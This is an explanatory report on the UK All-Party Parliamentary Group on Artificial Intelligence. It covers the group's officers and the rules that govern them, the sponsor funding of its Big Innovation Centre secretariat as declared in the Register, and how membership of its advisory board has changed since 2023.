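# The UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence: its officers, secretariat, advisory board and witnesses

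## What the group is and who its officers have been

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is an informal group of British MPs and peers, from several parties, who share an interest in AI. It began in January 2017 and meets in committee rooms at Westminster, mostly to hear invited speakers from companies, universities and public bodies. Its secretariat, a think tank called Big Innovation Centre, runs it day to day, and a board of outside members comments on its programme.

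Parliament has hundreds of all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs), on subjects from beer and jazz to nuclear energy. MPs and peers start them on their own initiative. The Commons Committee on Standards, which oversees the rules for these groups, states in *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* that they "are not official parliamentary bodies". Parliament does keep a public Register of them, which lists each group's officers, its secretariat and the outside help it has declared. The civic technology charity mySociety notes in *New on TheyWorkForYou* (2025) that APPGs have no formal powers but can still be influential, which makes them "key sites for lobbying".

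Unlike an APPG, a select committee has members appointed by the House and the power to send for witnesses and documents, and the government has to respond to its reports. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a select committee of MPs and peers, published a report on AI in September 2026, and ministers have to reply to it. They would not have to reply if APPG AI published the same recommendations.

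That makes the group's description of itself hard to accept. In its programme for 2023–2024, APPG AI called itself "the permanent authoritative voice within UK Parliament" on AI. It added the word "only" in its next brochure, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, for 2024–2025, and kept it in the brochure of the same title for 2026–2027. Others have repeated the phrase, including the University of Sheffield, whose *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board* uses it one sentence after calling the group informal.

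"Permanent" is wrong because APPGs end at every general election. Nick Smith MP confirmed this in a written answer of 21 May 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2026), when he cited the rules for groups "when they are dissolved at a General Election". Members have to form the group again after the election. "Authoritative" can only mean well informed, since the group has no parliamentary authority. As for "only", the Commons has a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that deals with AI, and both of the group's present co-chairs have served on select committees with AI in their remit. Another APPG, first registered on 13 April 2026, has a related purpose, according to its entry in Parallel Parliament's *Data and Emerging Technologies APPG* (2026).

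APPG AI has focused on AI for almost ten years, whereas the House of Lords set up a committee on the subject in 2017 and closed it after it had reported. That continuity is useful, but it doesn't give the group official standing.

### Officers since 2017

Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* traces the group to an extraordinary general meeting in 2016 and dates its launch to January 2017. According to King's College London's *King's staff and students part of All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, its early subjects included employment, data, standards and regulation, and Britain's strengths in AI. Stephen Metcalfe, then Conservative MP for South Basildon and East Thurrock, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones co-chaired the group from 2017.

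The group's officers are MPs or peers whom it elects to posts such as chair or vice-chair. The group lists them in its programmes and brochures. The Register also lists them, and the independent website Parallel Parliament copies that list. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* (2024) gives 29 March 2017 as the date of first registration, two months after the launch. The start and end dates it gives for individual officers are probably those of Register editions rather than elections, because so many officers share the same dates.

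| Date | Chair or co-chairs | Other officers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Stephen Metcalfe MP (Conservative), Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | Chris Green MP, Mark Hendrick MP, Carol Monaghan MP, Lord Broers, Lord Janvrin, Baroness Kramer, Bishop of Oxford | Parallel Parliament, except for Clement-Jones |
| September 2023 | Metcalfe, Clement-Jones | Vice-chairs: Sir Peter Bottomley MP, Patrick Grady MP, Sir Mark Hendrick MP, Justin Madders MP, Carol Monaghan MP, Earl of Erroll, Lord Janvrin, Lord Knight, Baroness Kramer, Baroness McGregor-Smith, Baroness Rock, Viscount Stansgate, Lord Willetts. Secretary: Chris Green MP. Treasurer: Bishop of Oxford | APPG AI, 2023–2024 programme |
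| January to May 2024 | Metcalfe | Vice-chairs: Dawn Butler MP (Labour), Dean Russell MP (Conservative). A fourth officer, probably Clement-Jones | Parallel Parliament |
| October 2024 | Allison Gardner MP (Labour), Clement-Jones | Vice-chairs: Butler, Lord Ranger of Northwood (Conservative). Honorary vice-chair: Lord Taylor of Warwick (non-affiliated) | APPG AI, 2024–2025 brochure |
| First half of 2026 | Gardner, Clement-Jones | Vice-chairs: Butler, Ranger. Honorary vice-chairs: Taylor, Baroness Uddin (non-affiliated) | APPG AI, 2026–2027 brochure |

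The September 2023 list names 17 officers, ten of them peers. Fifteen officers disappear from the Register copy on 13 December 2023, and Butler and Russell join on 24 January 2024. New rules led to these removals, as the next part of this section explains. Most of those removed had done nothing to lose their posts. Hendrick, Stansgate, Janvrin, Kramer and McGregor-Smith stayed on as ordinary members and are still on the membership list for 2026–2027.

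The sources disagree about two vice-chairs. The group's programme lists Sir Peter Bottomley as a vice-chair in September 2023, but Parallel Parliament's copy of the Register does not include him among present or past officers. Parallel Parliament lists Lord Holmes of Richmond as a vice-chair from November 2018 to December 2023, but the programme omits him. One of the two lists was presumably out of date.

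Parallel Parliament's entry for early 2024 gives a total of four current officers but names only three. The fourth is most likely Clement-Jones, who was co-chair both before and after and is not listed among the former officers. It could also be Bottomley, though it would be odd for the group to have dropped its co-chair for a few months and kept a vice-chair.

Metcalfe left Parliament at the general election of July 2024. Gardner entered it at the same election, as MP for Stoke-on-Trent South according to UK Parliament's *Dr Allison Gardner*, so she took over as the Commons co-chair within about three months. The group's transcripts agree with the brochures. APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025) lists her and Clement-Jones as co-chairs at a meeting on 20 January 2025, and APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) lists Clement-Jones as co-chair and Butler as vice-chair on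 12 May. The same people hold the four main posts in the October 2024 brochure and the 2026 one. The only addition is Baroness Uddin, who is an ordinary member in the earlier brochure and an honorary vice-chair in the later one.

### The rules on officers

The Commons makes the rules for APPGs, even though peers belong to them. It first regulated the groups' registration in December 1985 and agreed a fuller set of rules in May 2014. The current version came out of an inquiry by the Committee on Standards into how open APPGs were to outside influence. On 18 July 2023, the committee published its revised *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), the day before MPs debated it. Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) reproduces the debate, in which a minister said on the government's behalf that the rules should limit undue influence without deterring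 groups from meeting.

They came into effect on 31 March 2024. PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024) lists the main changes:

- a group must have exactly four officers, at least two of them MPs;
- it must have at least 20 members;
- an MP may be an officer of no more than six groups;
- no foreign government may provide or pay for a secretariat.

The *Code of governance* of Policy Connect, which runs several APPGs, also requires at least one officer from the governing party and one from the main opposition. Before 2024, a group needed at least four officers. Four is now also the maximum, so a group with 17 officers had to drop most of them.

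The cap is meant to make officers responsible for the group, since nobody in particular has to answer for it when there are 17 of them. The committee wanted to go further for groups with outside funding. The Committee on Standards' *Committee announces new proposals to tighten rules and improve transparency* proposed making the four officers of such a group jointly and severally liable for keeping the additional rules that apply to it, so each officer could be held fully responsible. It also proposed that the group's annual general meeting should need eight members of either House present, compared with five for a group with no benefits to register. Both proposals matter to the AI group because it depends on sponsorship.

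APPG AI's present line-up only just meets the test on officers. Gardner and Butler are the two MPs, and both belong to the governing party, Labour. Ranger belongs to the main opposition party, the Conservatives. Another MP would have to replace Butler if she stepped down, and another Conservative would have to replace Ranger.

Clement-Jones can be co-chair although he is a peer, because the rule that the chair must be an MP applies only to the "Chair and Registered Contact". Every group has one, who answers to the parliamentary authorities for the group's conduct. The House of Commons reserved that role for MPs in the previous version of the Guide too. A registration form from before the cap, still on the website of British Bioethanol, states that a group may appoint peers to any other position, including co-chair.

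The practice has continued under the new rules. mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2025), which compares editions of the Register, shows that in early 2025 the entry for the APPG on the Future of Financial Services listed Dame Harriett Baldwin MP as Chair and Registered Contact and Lord Sharkey as Co-Chair. The arrangement at APPG AI is therefore ordinary, provided that Gardner holds the registered role, which Metcalfe held before her.

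The group lists six people as officers, including its honorary vice-chairs, Taylor and Uddin, but the rules permit only four. The most likely explanation is that an honorary post is a courtesy title that carries no duties under the Guide and does not count towards the four registered places. The group could then use it to recognise a supporter when every registered post is taken. If so, Taylor and Uddin are members with a title, and the other four are accountable for the group.

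### What the co-chairs have argued

Clement-Jones has the longer record on AI policy. He chaired the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, proposed a voluntary code of ethical principles for AI across all sectors. The committee thought a blanket law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage.

He has since pressed for binding duties in specific areas. In September 2024 he introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, a private member's bill in the Lords. It would require public bodies to assess the effects of an automated system before using it to make decisions about people, publish information about it, and give those people a way to dispute the result. In his book of the same year, *Living with the Algorithm*, he argues more broadly for regulating AI according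 to risk and building on common international standards. Until late 2025 he was also a vice-chair of the Digital Regulation and Responsibility group. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation and Responsibility APPG* describes the group as wanting both stronger enforcement of existing law and new policy.

In a Commons debate on the creative industries on 27 January 2025, excerpted in Beyond the Vote's *The Westminster lens*, Gardner introduced herself as co-chair of the group and a member of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She drew on her experience as an academic who has built AI models to argue for protecting the creative industries and the quality of what they produce. Her argument is a little unusual, since most defenders of copyright in these debates start from the artist's point of view.

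She contributed again on 7 May 2025, when MPs debated the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) shows that the debate had turned largely to whether AI companies should need licences to use creative work and whether it was fair to make creators opt out. Her other contributions cover technology sovereignty, meaning how far Britain depends on foreign suppliers, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

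Both co-chairs want more protection than AI companies would choose for themselves. Clement-Jones has concentrated on automated decisions by the state, and Gardner, in these debates, on creative work and national capability. Their speeches and bills do not represent group policy, because an APPG cannot commit its members to a position.

Gardner joined the Commons committee on 21 October 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Dr Allison Gardner*. The committee and the APPG differ in status. As a committee member, she could help make recommendations that ministers had to respond to, while through the APPG she could invite ministers to a meeting.

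### Whether the group is on the current Register

The group's page on Parallel Parliament is out of date and may lead readers to think that the group no longer exists. A copy from September 2025 still lists Metcalfe as chair, more than a year after he left the Commons, and says the page was last updated on 30 May 2024, the day Parliament dissolved for the general election. Meanwhile, the group was holding meetings under Gardner and printing brochures with her name on them.

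The stale page is only a reason to check whether the group registered again after the election. If it had, Parallel Parliament should have picked up the new officers, as it has for other groups, but the site is unofficial and could have failed to match a new entry to an old page. It puts a warning on some groups that have dropped out of the Register. Its page for the Digital Regulation and Responsibility group, for instance, says that the group was missing from the edition of 13 April 2026 and "may be defunct". The AI page had no such note, which is mildly reassuring, but that might be because nobody had updated the page since May 2024, which is also why it didn't list Gardner.

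The Register itself is better evidence. The office of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards (2020) keeps it and publishes a new edition roughly every six weeks, and mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* compares each edition with the one before. The AI group is not among the 42 groups whose entries changed between 2 January and 12 February 2025 (mySociety, 2025), nor among the 34 that changed by 28 March. It is also absent from the 44 updates between 31 July and 9 September 2025 (mySociety, 2025), the 199 between then and 1 December (mySociety, 2025), and the 105 between 18 May and 29 June 2026 (mySociety, 2026).

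APPG AI's absence from the updates does not show whether it is registered, because they leave out both unregistered groups and registered groups whose details have not changed. New and removed groups are listed separately. The autumn 2025 comparison is the most informative of the five, because a registered group must hold an annual general meeting, and the new date then appears as a change. Many groups formed after the 2024 election held their meetings that autumn. If APPG AI registered in autumn 2024, it might have been expected to appear in that comparison. But its meeting could equally have been in the winter or spring, in which case the change would appear in the comparisons from December 2025 to May 2026, beginning with mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026).

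The group has stayed active. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) is the transcript of a meeting in a House of Lords committee room on 26 January 2026, and the 2026–2027 programme includes a joint session with the APPG on Fusion Energy in April 2026. But neither this activity nor Gardner's use of the title in the Commons establishes that her group has been registered since the 2024 election, which remains unconfirmed either way.

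The current edition of the register, on Parliament's website, shows whether the group is registered and who its officers are. If the group is listed under "Artificial Intelligence" and its brochure is accurate, the entry should name Gardner as Chair and Registered Contact, list Clement-Jones, Butler and Ranger as the other three officers, and not mention Taylor or Uddin. If there is no such entry, the group may still be registered under a new name, which would appear in the full list.

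## The secretariat and who pays for it

The officers are responsible for APPG AI, but Big Innovation Centre, its secretariat since 2017, does most of the group's work. The Centre is a company registered in England and Wales (number 8613849), and its chief executive is Professor Birgitte Andersen. APPG AI's September 2023 programme listed Andersen and a project coordinator as the secretariat, but the June 2026 brochure names only Andersen.

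Messages to the group go to the Centre. The group's email address is on the Centre's domain, and the copy of the Register on Parallel Parliament lists Andersen as the contact for public enquiries.

### What the Centre does

In the June 2026 brochure, APPG AI describes the secretariat's job as running the programme, organising the outputs, "advocacy and outreach", and managing relations with stakeholders and partners. The calendar includes at least six evidence meetings and four advisory board meetings a year, plus briefings and joint events. For each evidence meeting, the Centre finds speakers, records the session and produces a brief for both Houses. The 2023 programme allowed about two weeks to post the recording online.

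APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025), a brief on a meeting held that January, names the group as author and the Centre as publisher. According to its introduction, it covers only the crucial parts of the discussion and omits some points. As the secretariat, the Centre is responsible for the briefs, so it presumably decides what to leave out.

Big Innovation Centre also organises receptions, typically on the terrace of the Commons or the Lords. It says that around 200 people usually attend and that it often holds the receptions in partnership with outside organisations.

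Pavilion, the Centre's website and app, holds the group's events calendar, its publications and videos since 2017, and a directory of people. An undated APPG AI leaflet describes two kinds of account. The free one gives access to publications, recordings and online meetings. "Standard membership" adds priority booking for in-person meetings and the annual reception, the right to post in the forum and the library, and a listing as an official member. The Centre now offers a similar status, Associate, whose holders receive invitations before the public does.

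Neither status makes anyone a member of the group in the way an MP or peer is. The 2015 guide from the Committee on Standards allowed a group to admit outsiders and charge them a fee, but not to give them a vote.

### How the money moves

Sponsors pay the Centre, which works for the group. The group receives services rather than cash, so the Register lists the arrangement as a benefit in kind. Parallel Parliament's copy of the Register lists no financial benefits, which are payments to the group itself.

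Secretariats must not hold a group's funds, and only officers may have access to them, according to the current Guide to the Rules, which Nick Smith MP quoted in a written answer of March 2026 reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Sponsorship of the AI group falls outside that rule if the money is the Centre's own income, paid for its services, but not if sponsors give it to the group and the Centre merely holds it. The Register entries fit the first arrangement. In its 2023 programme, the group is vaguer, asking for contributions "to support our work" and directing enquiries about the sponsorship package to the secretariat.

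According to the programme, sponsorship pays for research, publications, events, video, finding speakers, the website, communications and "policy impact". The programme also says that the group receives no support from the national budget or taxes, but the list of supporters includes Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The statement can be right only if Innovate UK gave something other than money, or if the statement means only that the group has no budget from the state.

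Parallel Parliament's copy has these entries:

| Period | Declared payers | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2017 to 22 January 2018 | Seven: Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC | Secretariat |
| 10 July 2017 to 9 July 2018 | None named apart from the Centre | Secretariat; in a second entry, evidence gathering, research, printing, workshops and panels |
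| 10 July 2018 to 9 July 2019 | None named apart from the Centre | Secretariat |
| 10 July 2019 to 9 July 2020 | None named apart from the Centre | Secretariat |
| 13 January 2020 to 12 January 2021 | Thirteen: Blue Prism, British Standards Institution (BSI), CMS, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger Group, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto | Secretariat; in a second entry, running costs such as printing, outside venues and travel |
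| 13 January 2021 to 12 January 2022 | Seven: BSI, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC | Secretariat |
| 13 January 2022 to 12 January 2023 | The same seven as in 2021 | Secretariat |
| 13 January 2023 to 12 January 2024 | Seven: BSI, Brunel University London, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC | Secretariat |
| 13 January 2024 to 12 January 2025 | The same seven as in 2023 | Secretariat |

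Deloitte and PwC are in every list that names payers. So is the law firm CMS, if one counts Olswang, which merged into it in 2017. BSI and the law firm Osborne Clarke have been listed since 2020. Microsoft and Oracle are listed only in 2020.

Few AI developers are among the group's listed payers, at least up to January 2025. Five of the seven payers in the last two lists are law, accountancy or consulting firms. Such firms advise clients on adopting AI and complying with AI law, so they have a commercial interest in the subject whether Parliament regulates heavily or lightly.

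The overlaps in the dates probably come from re-registration after general elections. The start dates of 10 July 2017 and 13 January 2020 each fall about a month after an election.

Parallel Parliament's copy of the group's entries lists no payer except the Centre from late January 2018 until January 2020. The 2015 guide required a group to disclose in its entry when an outside donor was funding its secretariat. The Centre may have paid for the secretariat itself in those two years, though that would be surprising, since there were seven sponsors before and thirteen after. Otherwise, either the group's entries were incomplete or Parallel Parliament failed to copy part of them. The old editions of the Register, which Parliament has kept online since May 2015, would settle the question.

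The sources also differ for 2023. The September programme lists 13 supporters and the Register copy lists seven payers, but only six organisations are on both lists. AMI Limited, BT, Cognizant, Duolingo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Innovate UK and Rialto appear only in the programme, and PwC appears only in the Register. Some supporters may have given too little to need declaring, or joined during the year. But a group has 28 days to register a change, and the entry that began in January 2024 repeats the same seven names, so the group may have renewed the old entry without updating it.

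### How much, and who pays now

Parallel Parliament's copy gives no values for any of these entries. The Register itself should, because groups have to declare benefits in kind in bands of £1,500. For example, mySociety's comparison of the June and July 2025 editions shows that the British Healthcare Trades Association and Newlife were paying Tendo Consulting to run the APPG on Access to Disability Equipment for a year. The group declared the service as worth between £22,501 and £24,000. The AI group probably costs more to run, but that is a guess based on its ten regular meetings a year and its receptions.

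Even a declared value would not show how much the sponsors had paid, because the 2015 guide told groups to value staff services at their cost to the employer, including pensions and office space. If sponsors paid the Centre more than this cost, the surplus would not appear in the Register. The Centre's public accounts at Companies House are a better place to look for it, although small companies can file accounts with little detail.

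The group's income and expenditure statement is another possible source. Under the 2015 guide, any group that received more than £12,500 a year from outside Parliament, in money or in kind, had to publish one. In 2023 the Committee on Standards proposed requiring every group to publish one, even those with nothing to report. The old form encouraged groups to name their donors but did not require it, so the statement is more useful for finding totals than donors' names.

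Parallel Parliament also has no entry that starts after January 2024, and the last declared period ended in January 2025. The June 2026 brochure has no section on sponsorship, unlike the 2023 programme. To find out who pays for the group today, a reader would need to check the current Register, if the group is on it.

### "Appointed by the UK Parliament"

APPGs arrange their own secretariats and then declare them, so the June 2026 brochure is wrong to state on its last page that the Centre "is appointed by the UK Parliament as the Group's Secretariat". Samantha Dixon, a local government minister, described registration and compliance as a matter for Parliament in a January 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament, but registering a secretariat is different from choosing one.

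The mistake looks like loose drafting. The brochure's governance page has only "appointed", with no mention of Parliament, and APPG AI (2026) used the same wording in a version dated November 2025. It is still a bad mistake, because potential sponsors and speakers read the brochure and could think that Parliament had selected the company they were dealing with. The 2015 guide told groups not to present themselves in a way that could lead people to confuse them with select committees.

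### The dispute over commercial funding

The AI group's funding model is common among APPGs, and MPs have argued about it for years. Lord Clement-Jones, now the AI group's co-chair, sat on the Speakers' Working Group on All-Party Groups (2012), which examined the groups' activity for the Speakers of both Houses. The Committee on Standards opened its own inquiry in October 2020. When it published its first report in April 2022, there were 744 groups, according to The Independent's *MPs call for reforms to prevent 'next great parliamentary scandal'*.

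The committee feared that companies were in effect buying access to MPs and peers. It also saw a real possibility that commercial interests had lobbied for some groups to be set up. openDemocracy's *Calls for lobbying crackdown after we expose £13m 'backdoor' to MPs* reports that the news site's own investigation found weapons makers and private healthcare firms among those involved. The committee's chair, Chris Bryant, focused on the firms that run the groups, writing in *MPs should run a mile from groups controlled by lobbyists* that every lobbying company saw an APPG as "an ideal way of making a quick buck".

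A response published in the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Responses to consultation on guidance* (2022) describes a secretariat that tried to sell sponsorship of APPGs to outside funders, an example of what critics had in mind. Big Innovation Centre openly offers sponsorship of the AI group, which the rules allow as long as the group declares it.

There is a good case for outside secretariats too. MPs' staff have little time to organise meetings, and King's College London's guide for researchers says outside money lets groups carry out research and hold public events. In its final report of April 2023, the Committee on Standards repeated its warning about commercial influence but decided against banning or severely restricting outside secretariats, because there was little support for that in either House. Instead it proposed extra duties for groups with more than £1,500 a year in outside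 benefits. These groups would have to publish an annual report, and an MP from outside the group, nominated by the Speaker, would chair each group's annual general meeting.

In an answer of May 2026 on Parallel Parliament, Nick Smith quoted the ban on secretariats funded by foreign governments. The ban does not mention foreign companies, so American firms such as Microsoft and Oracle could still pay for the AI group's secretariat.

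These criticisms concern APPGs in general, and the committee's 2023 report does not mention the AI group. Sponsors were already paying for the group's secretariat in January 2017, the month it launched, but that would be true whether the idea came from parliamentarians or companies.

Big Innovation Centre says on its website that it and the APPGs it serves "have always adhered to anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines", but does not specify which guidelines. On the same page it offers to "provide our clients with access to the relevant people". The committee was worried about access, though arranging it is not the same as lobbying for a particular decision. The group's record on transparency is mixed. It has named its payers for most years, though there is a gap of almost two years and the differences in 2023 are unexplained.

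Members of the public can also ask a group's secretariat about its clients or donors. Under the 2015 guide, a consultancy that ran a group had to disclose its commercial clients from the previous 12 months, either online or within 28 days of a request. A charity or other non-profit body had to disclose only commercial donors who had given it more than £5,000. The committee's 2023 rules kept the duty on consultancies and required the group to register the original source of the money. Big Innovation Centre calls itself a think tank but also writes of its "clients", so it is not obvious which duty applies. It would be safer to ask for both its clients and its donors.

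The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards has enforced this rule against another group, the APPG for Boxing. In a case published by UK Parliament, a man complained that the group had not given him its secretariat's client list within 28 days. The Commissioner found that the group had broken the rule because it confused the client list with its own membership list. The Commissioner also found that the group had committed a second breach by leaving its secretariat's services out of the registration form it submitted in August 2021.

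## Who sits on the advisory board and what a seat means

Most of the organisations that pay for APPG AI's secretariat also have a say in its programme, through a seat on the group's Permanent Advisory Board. In June 2026 the board had 20 members, all from outside Parliament. Thirteen worked for companies or professional firms, and the other seven came from universities, policy organisations and BSI, the national standards body.

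### What the board does

Under APPG AI's September 2023 programme, the board meets quarterly to "co-set strategy on topics" and to comment on the group's output in board members' own fields. In its October 2024 brochure, APPG AI goes further, describing a board that shapes strategy with the officers and offers "direction for the group's initiatives", which is a strong term for an advisory role. The officers presumably have the last word, because they answer to Parliament for the group and the board doesn't, though APPG AI never says so plainly in its brochures.

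The board has little time for either job. In 2023 and 2024 the group scheduled an hour for each board meeting, often just before an evidence meeting or a reception. With 13 members, that is less than five minutes each. The board had 24 members in May 2025, who would get two and a half minutes each if meetings still last an hour (the later brochures give dates but no times). Members can presumably also send comments to the secretariat.

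The board's influence is hard to judge. In October 2024, the group planned sessions for June to November 2025 on autonomous vehicles, Britain's leadership in AI, manufacturing and AI hardware. By May 2025, it had replaced all four topics with intellectual property, defence, finance and insurance, and mental health. The board was due to meet in December 2024 and March 2025 and may have asked for the changes, but the officers or Big Innovation Centre could have made them for other reasons. For example, the government had just consulted on copyright and AI, which would be enough to explain the session on intellectual property.

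Neither the brochures nor the secretariat's web page about the group mentions minutes that would show whether the board influenced a particular meeting, so anyone who needs to know would have to ask the secretariat. They also don't explain who chooses the members, how long they serve, whether they declare interests, or what happens if the board and the officers disagree. The nearest thing to a selection rule is Big Innovation Centre's statement on the web page that it wants the board to represent all sectors, from finance and defence to universities and think tanks.

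### Sponsors and seats in 2023

In 2023, the advisory board had one member from each sponsor and no other members. Big Innovation Centre's July programme lists nine board members, one from each of nine sponsors: AMI Limited, BSI, Brunel University London, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Innovate UK, Osborne Clarke and Rialto. The September programme adds BT, Cognizant, Duolingo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise as sponsors, each with a board member, bringing both totals to thirteen. Both programmes state that "Representatives from our Partner organisations sit on the Permanent Advisory Board."

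Four sponsors and their four representatives all appeared within about two months. The simplest explanation is that sponsorship included a seat, but the match does not prove it. The group could have recruited its advisers first and then asked their employers to contribute.

Parallel Parliament's copy of the Register's 2023 entry leaves out seven of the thirteen organisations with seats on the advisory board and includes PwC, which had no seat.

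The July programme suggests an innocent explanation for part of the gap. BT, Cognizant, Duolingo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were not yet sponsors in July, so the group could not have named them in January. AMI, Innovate UK and Rialto may have joined between January and July, and PwC may have left. The group probably failed to update the entry when renewing it for 2024, and its next entry supports that reading.

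### What comes with a seat

The next entry appears in mySociety's comparison of the June and July 2025 editions of the Register. The group registered it on 6 November 2024, for the year from 21 October, which confirms that APPG AI was on the Register after the 2024 general election. (mySociety's comparison shows many other groups' benefits as new at the same time, some of them registered almost a year before, so the site had probably only just started to record them.)

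The entry lists 19 organisations that pay Big Innovation Centre to run the group. All 19 had a seat on the board in the October 2024 brochure, which lists 20 members. The other member was Aled Owen of Onfido, an identity verification company that the entry does not list as a payer. Onfido may have joined too late to be included or had a free seat, or the group may have left it out by mistake.

Six of the seven organisations missing from the 2023 entry are in this one, and the seventh, Rialto, had left the board by then. This makes it more likely that most of them were already paying in 2023.

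Innovate UK is among the 19, so a public funder was helping to pay for the secretariat in 2024–2025, about a year after the group said it received no support from taxes.

The group valued the secretariat's services at between £90,001 and £91,500 for the year, or about £4,800 per sponsor if split equally. The actual contributions may have been quite different, because the entry does not break down the total and the declared value need not equal what the sponsors paid.

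The secretariat openly offers board seats to corporate partners. Big Innovation Centre's *Strategic Corporate Partnerships* lists representation on the board among the benefits, along with four board meetings a year, policy roundtables and associate status for up to four colleagues. It also promises that board members "help shape discussion priorities". The page gives no price. Another of the Centre's pages, *Driving digital transformation with APPGs*, invites organisations to choose "a membership, sponsorship, or co-sponsorship package".

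A seat usually means the member's employer has an arrangement with the secretariat. Parliament does not appoint the board, and the group has published nothing showing that its MPs and peers choose members for their expertise. Many members may well be experts, but a reader would have to look at their other work to confirm it.

The Centre also points out that it has never been "listed as a lobbying entity". This offers limited reassurance, because the statutory register of consultant lobbyists covers firms paid to contact ministers and the most senior civil servants for a client. A firm that only brought companies together with backbench MPs and peers would not have to register.

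### Who has joined and left since 2023

APPG AI's June 2026 brochure is the first to sort the board by sector. The following numbers use its headings for the earlier lists as well, with Innovate UK counted under governance and standards. Some of the smaller companies are hard to place, so the figures for earlier years are approximate.

| Date | Industry and technology | Legal, advisory and professional services | Universities | Governance and standards | Total | Joined since the previous list | Left since the previous list |
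|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 13 | BT, Cognizant, Duolingo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise | None |
| October 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 20 | Capgemini, Centre for the Governance of AI, Favom, Onfido, Queen Mary University of London, Santander, Uptitude, WindWorkX | Rialto |
| May 2025 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 24 | Automated Analytics, GenAirate, IFS, Meta, University of Surrey | Hewlett Packard Enterprise |
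| November 2025 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 22 | University of Sheffield | AMI, Duolingo, University of Surrey |
| June 2026 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 20 | Future of Life Institute, OC&C, University of Surrey (again), Wazoku | Automated Analytics, EY, GenAirate, Innovate UK, Onfido, Osborne Clarke |

IFS, which the brochure puts under industry and technology, is the software company and not the Institute for Fiscal Studies.

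Companies and professional firms held 15 of the 20 seats in October 2024 and 13 of 20 in June 2026. The number of academics rose from two to four over the same period. No trade union or consumer group appears on any of these lists, although the APPG's subjects include precarious work and digital rights. If the board does help to set topics, employers and suppliers have had far more say over sessions on those subjects than workers or customers.

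The board is called permanent, but only four of the nine organisations on it in July 2023 were still there in June 2026: BSI, Brunel, CMS and Deloitte. Each had kept the same representative. Other organisations have changed theirs, which suggests that the seat belongs to the employer. BT, for instance, replaced Zoe Webster, its AI director, with Daniel Wilson, a policy director. The Capgemini and Cognizant representatives head their firms' public sector business, so both firms presumably sell to government bodies.

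Meta had joined the board by May 2025, represented by Chris Yiu, its director of public policy for northern Europe. It is the only member that is a leading developer of general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have not been on any of the lists of board members since July 2023.

The group scheduled a session for 18 May 2026 on Britain's dependence on foreign technology, with "US Domination of the AI Ecosystem" as one of its headings. Meta, which had been on the board for at least a year by then, might have been expected to steer the group away from such an awkward subject. The session is weak evidence that sponsors cannot keep a topic off the programme.

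The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches how to govern advanced AI, had joined the board by October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, joined between November 2025 and June 2026. Of the board's 20 members, these two have the most obvious interest in AI risk.

The group declared GovAI as a paying sponsor in 2024–2025. It is not known whether Meta, the Future of Life Institute and the University of Sheffield pay. Meta was on the board by May 2025 but was still not in the group's entry at the end of July. Either Meta was not paying, or the group had failed to add a new sponsor, as it probably did in 2023.

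The University of Sheffield may have taken the same package as the Centre's corporate partners. The university does not mention payment in its announcement, but it says that four colleagues will support its representative as delegates, and the Centre offers corporate partners four extra places. This could be a coincidence, or universities may have different terms. If Meta and Sheffield were paying, a Register entry for the year from October 2025 ought to name them, and if the Future of Life Institute began to pay later, the group should have added it.

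### Members from policy, research and public bodies

The brochures list each member's name, job and employer, without a biography or the member's views on regulation. They show what kinds of expertise the group can call on but not what advice it gets.

**Scott Steedman**, director of standards at BSI, is on every list from July 2023 to June 2026. Standards are one way of regulating AI without detailed legislation, since a law or a customer can require a company to follow a standard published by a body such as BSI. In its May 2025 brochure, the group planned a session on regulation that would cover how AI companies could show that they met industry standards, and whether this called for self-certification or a formal certification body. BSI has expertise in that question, and it also has a commercial interest because it sells certification.

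**Sara El-Hanfy**, head of AI and machine learning at Innovate UK, is on the lists from July 2023 to APPG AI's November 2025 brochure, but the June 2026 brochure has nobody from Innovate UK. Big Innovation Centre, the secretariat, still showed El-Hanfy as a board member on its website in July 2026. However, it had not changed that list since at least October 2025, and the list still included Edward Fu of Duolingo, who was gone from the brochure by November. The brochures are the better guide, and they suggest the board lost its only member from a government agency between November 2025 and June 2026.

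**Markus Anderljung**, head of policy at GovAI, joined the board between September 2023 and October 2024 and was still a member in June 2026. The group has since paid more attention to the kind of AI that GovAI studies. For January 2026, it planned a session on future technologies that included artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. The planned topics included how to evaluate such systems, align them with human intentions and deploy them safely. The equivalent session in the May 2025 brochure had no item on AGI. Anderljung may have suggested the addition, but AGI was so widely discussed by then that the group would have needed little prompting.

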